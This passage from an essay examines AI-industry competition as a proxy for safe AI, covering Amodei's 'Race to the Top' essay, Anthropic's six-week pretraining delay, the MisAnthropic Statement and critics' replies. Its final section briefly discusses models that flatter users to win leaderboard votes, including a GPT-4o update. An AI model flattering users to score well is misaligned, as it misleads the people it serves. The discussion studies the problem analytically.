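Several AI companies are competing to build powerful AI while warning that it could be dangerous. This looks like the lock-in in Braganza's model. The goal is AI that benefits people at low risk, and the proxy is commercial and technical leadership. Nobody has measured the gap between the goal and the proxy, so the evidence consists of what companies and their critics say and do.

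Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts part of this description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and that a company that takes the lead speeds up the whole field. But he argues that a leading company can also start a "Race to the Top" by making responsible practices attractive to competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If so, caution helps a company compete, much as careful labs in Stewart and Plotkin's model gain from choosing better hypotheses.

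In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

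Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety and others had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using "safety branding" while quietly weakening its safety pledges. The introduction says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The signatories range from Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement appeared, raising more than $81 billion.

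The two sides disagree partly about whether a reputation for safety is a good proxy for safety. Amodei's race to the top depends on recruits, customers and journalists rewarding companies that behave responsibly. Competing for their approval should make AI safer if they can judge responsible behavior well. Otherwise, a company can gain more by looking safe than by being safe, which the signatories accuse Anthropic of doing. A delay is better evidence than a promise because the company gives up time, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much it gave up or how well Anthropic used the delay. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, which could make reputations more accurate.

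The delay shows that competition leaves Anthropic some freedom to act on its stated values. It is too recent to show whether a company that keeps acting on its values will fall behind. It is also hard to tell a company that competition forces to race from one that cares more about winning than it admits, since both would race and say they regretted having to.

Some critics welcome the delay but consider it inadequate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety encourages its rivals to join both races. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would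 build powerful AI first. He proposes laws on testing and on the pace of development, which would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

### Missing comparisons

None of these cases has a control group. Nobody can observe the same AI industry without public rankings, or the same company without rivals, so the cases cannot show how much of the damage competition caused.

The known cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025, and the one it explained in detail was the one that had become a public embarrassment. People rarely write about benchmarks that work, and companies have little reason to reveal failures that users haven't noticed. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often proxies fail.

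Finally, deliberate design is hard to distinguish from selection. Suppose the best-scoring of a developer's 27 private versions flatters voters. The engineers may have designed it to do so, or the versions may have differed by chance and the most flattering one won the most votes. The released model would look the same either way. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations if they had all 27 versions and their scores. Design would be more likely if every version flattered users more than the developer's earlier models did, and selection would be more likely if only the top scorers did. Singh and colleagues' proposal to publish every private score would supply part of this evidence.
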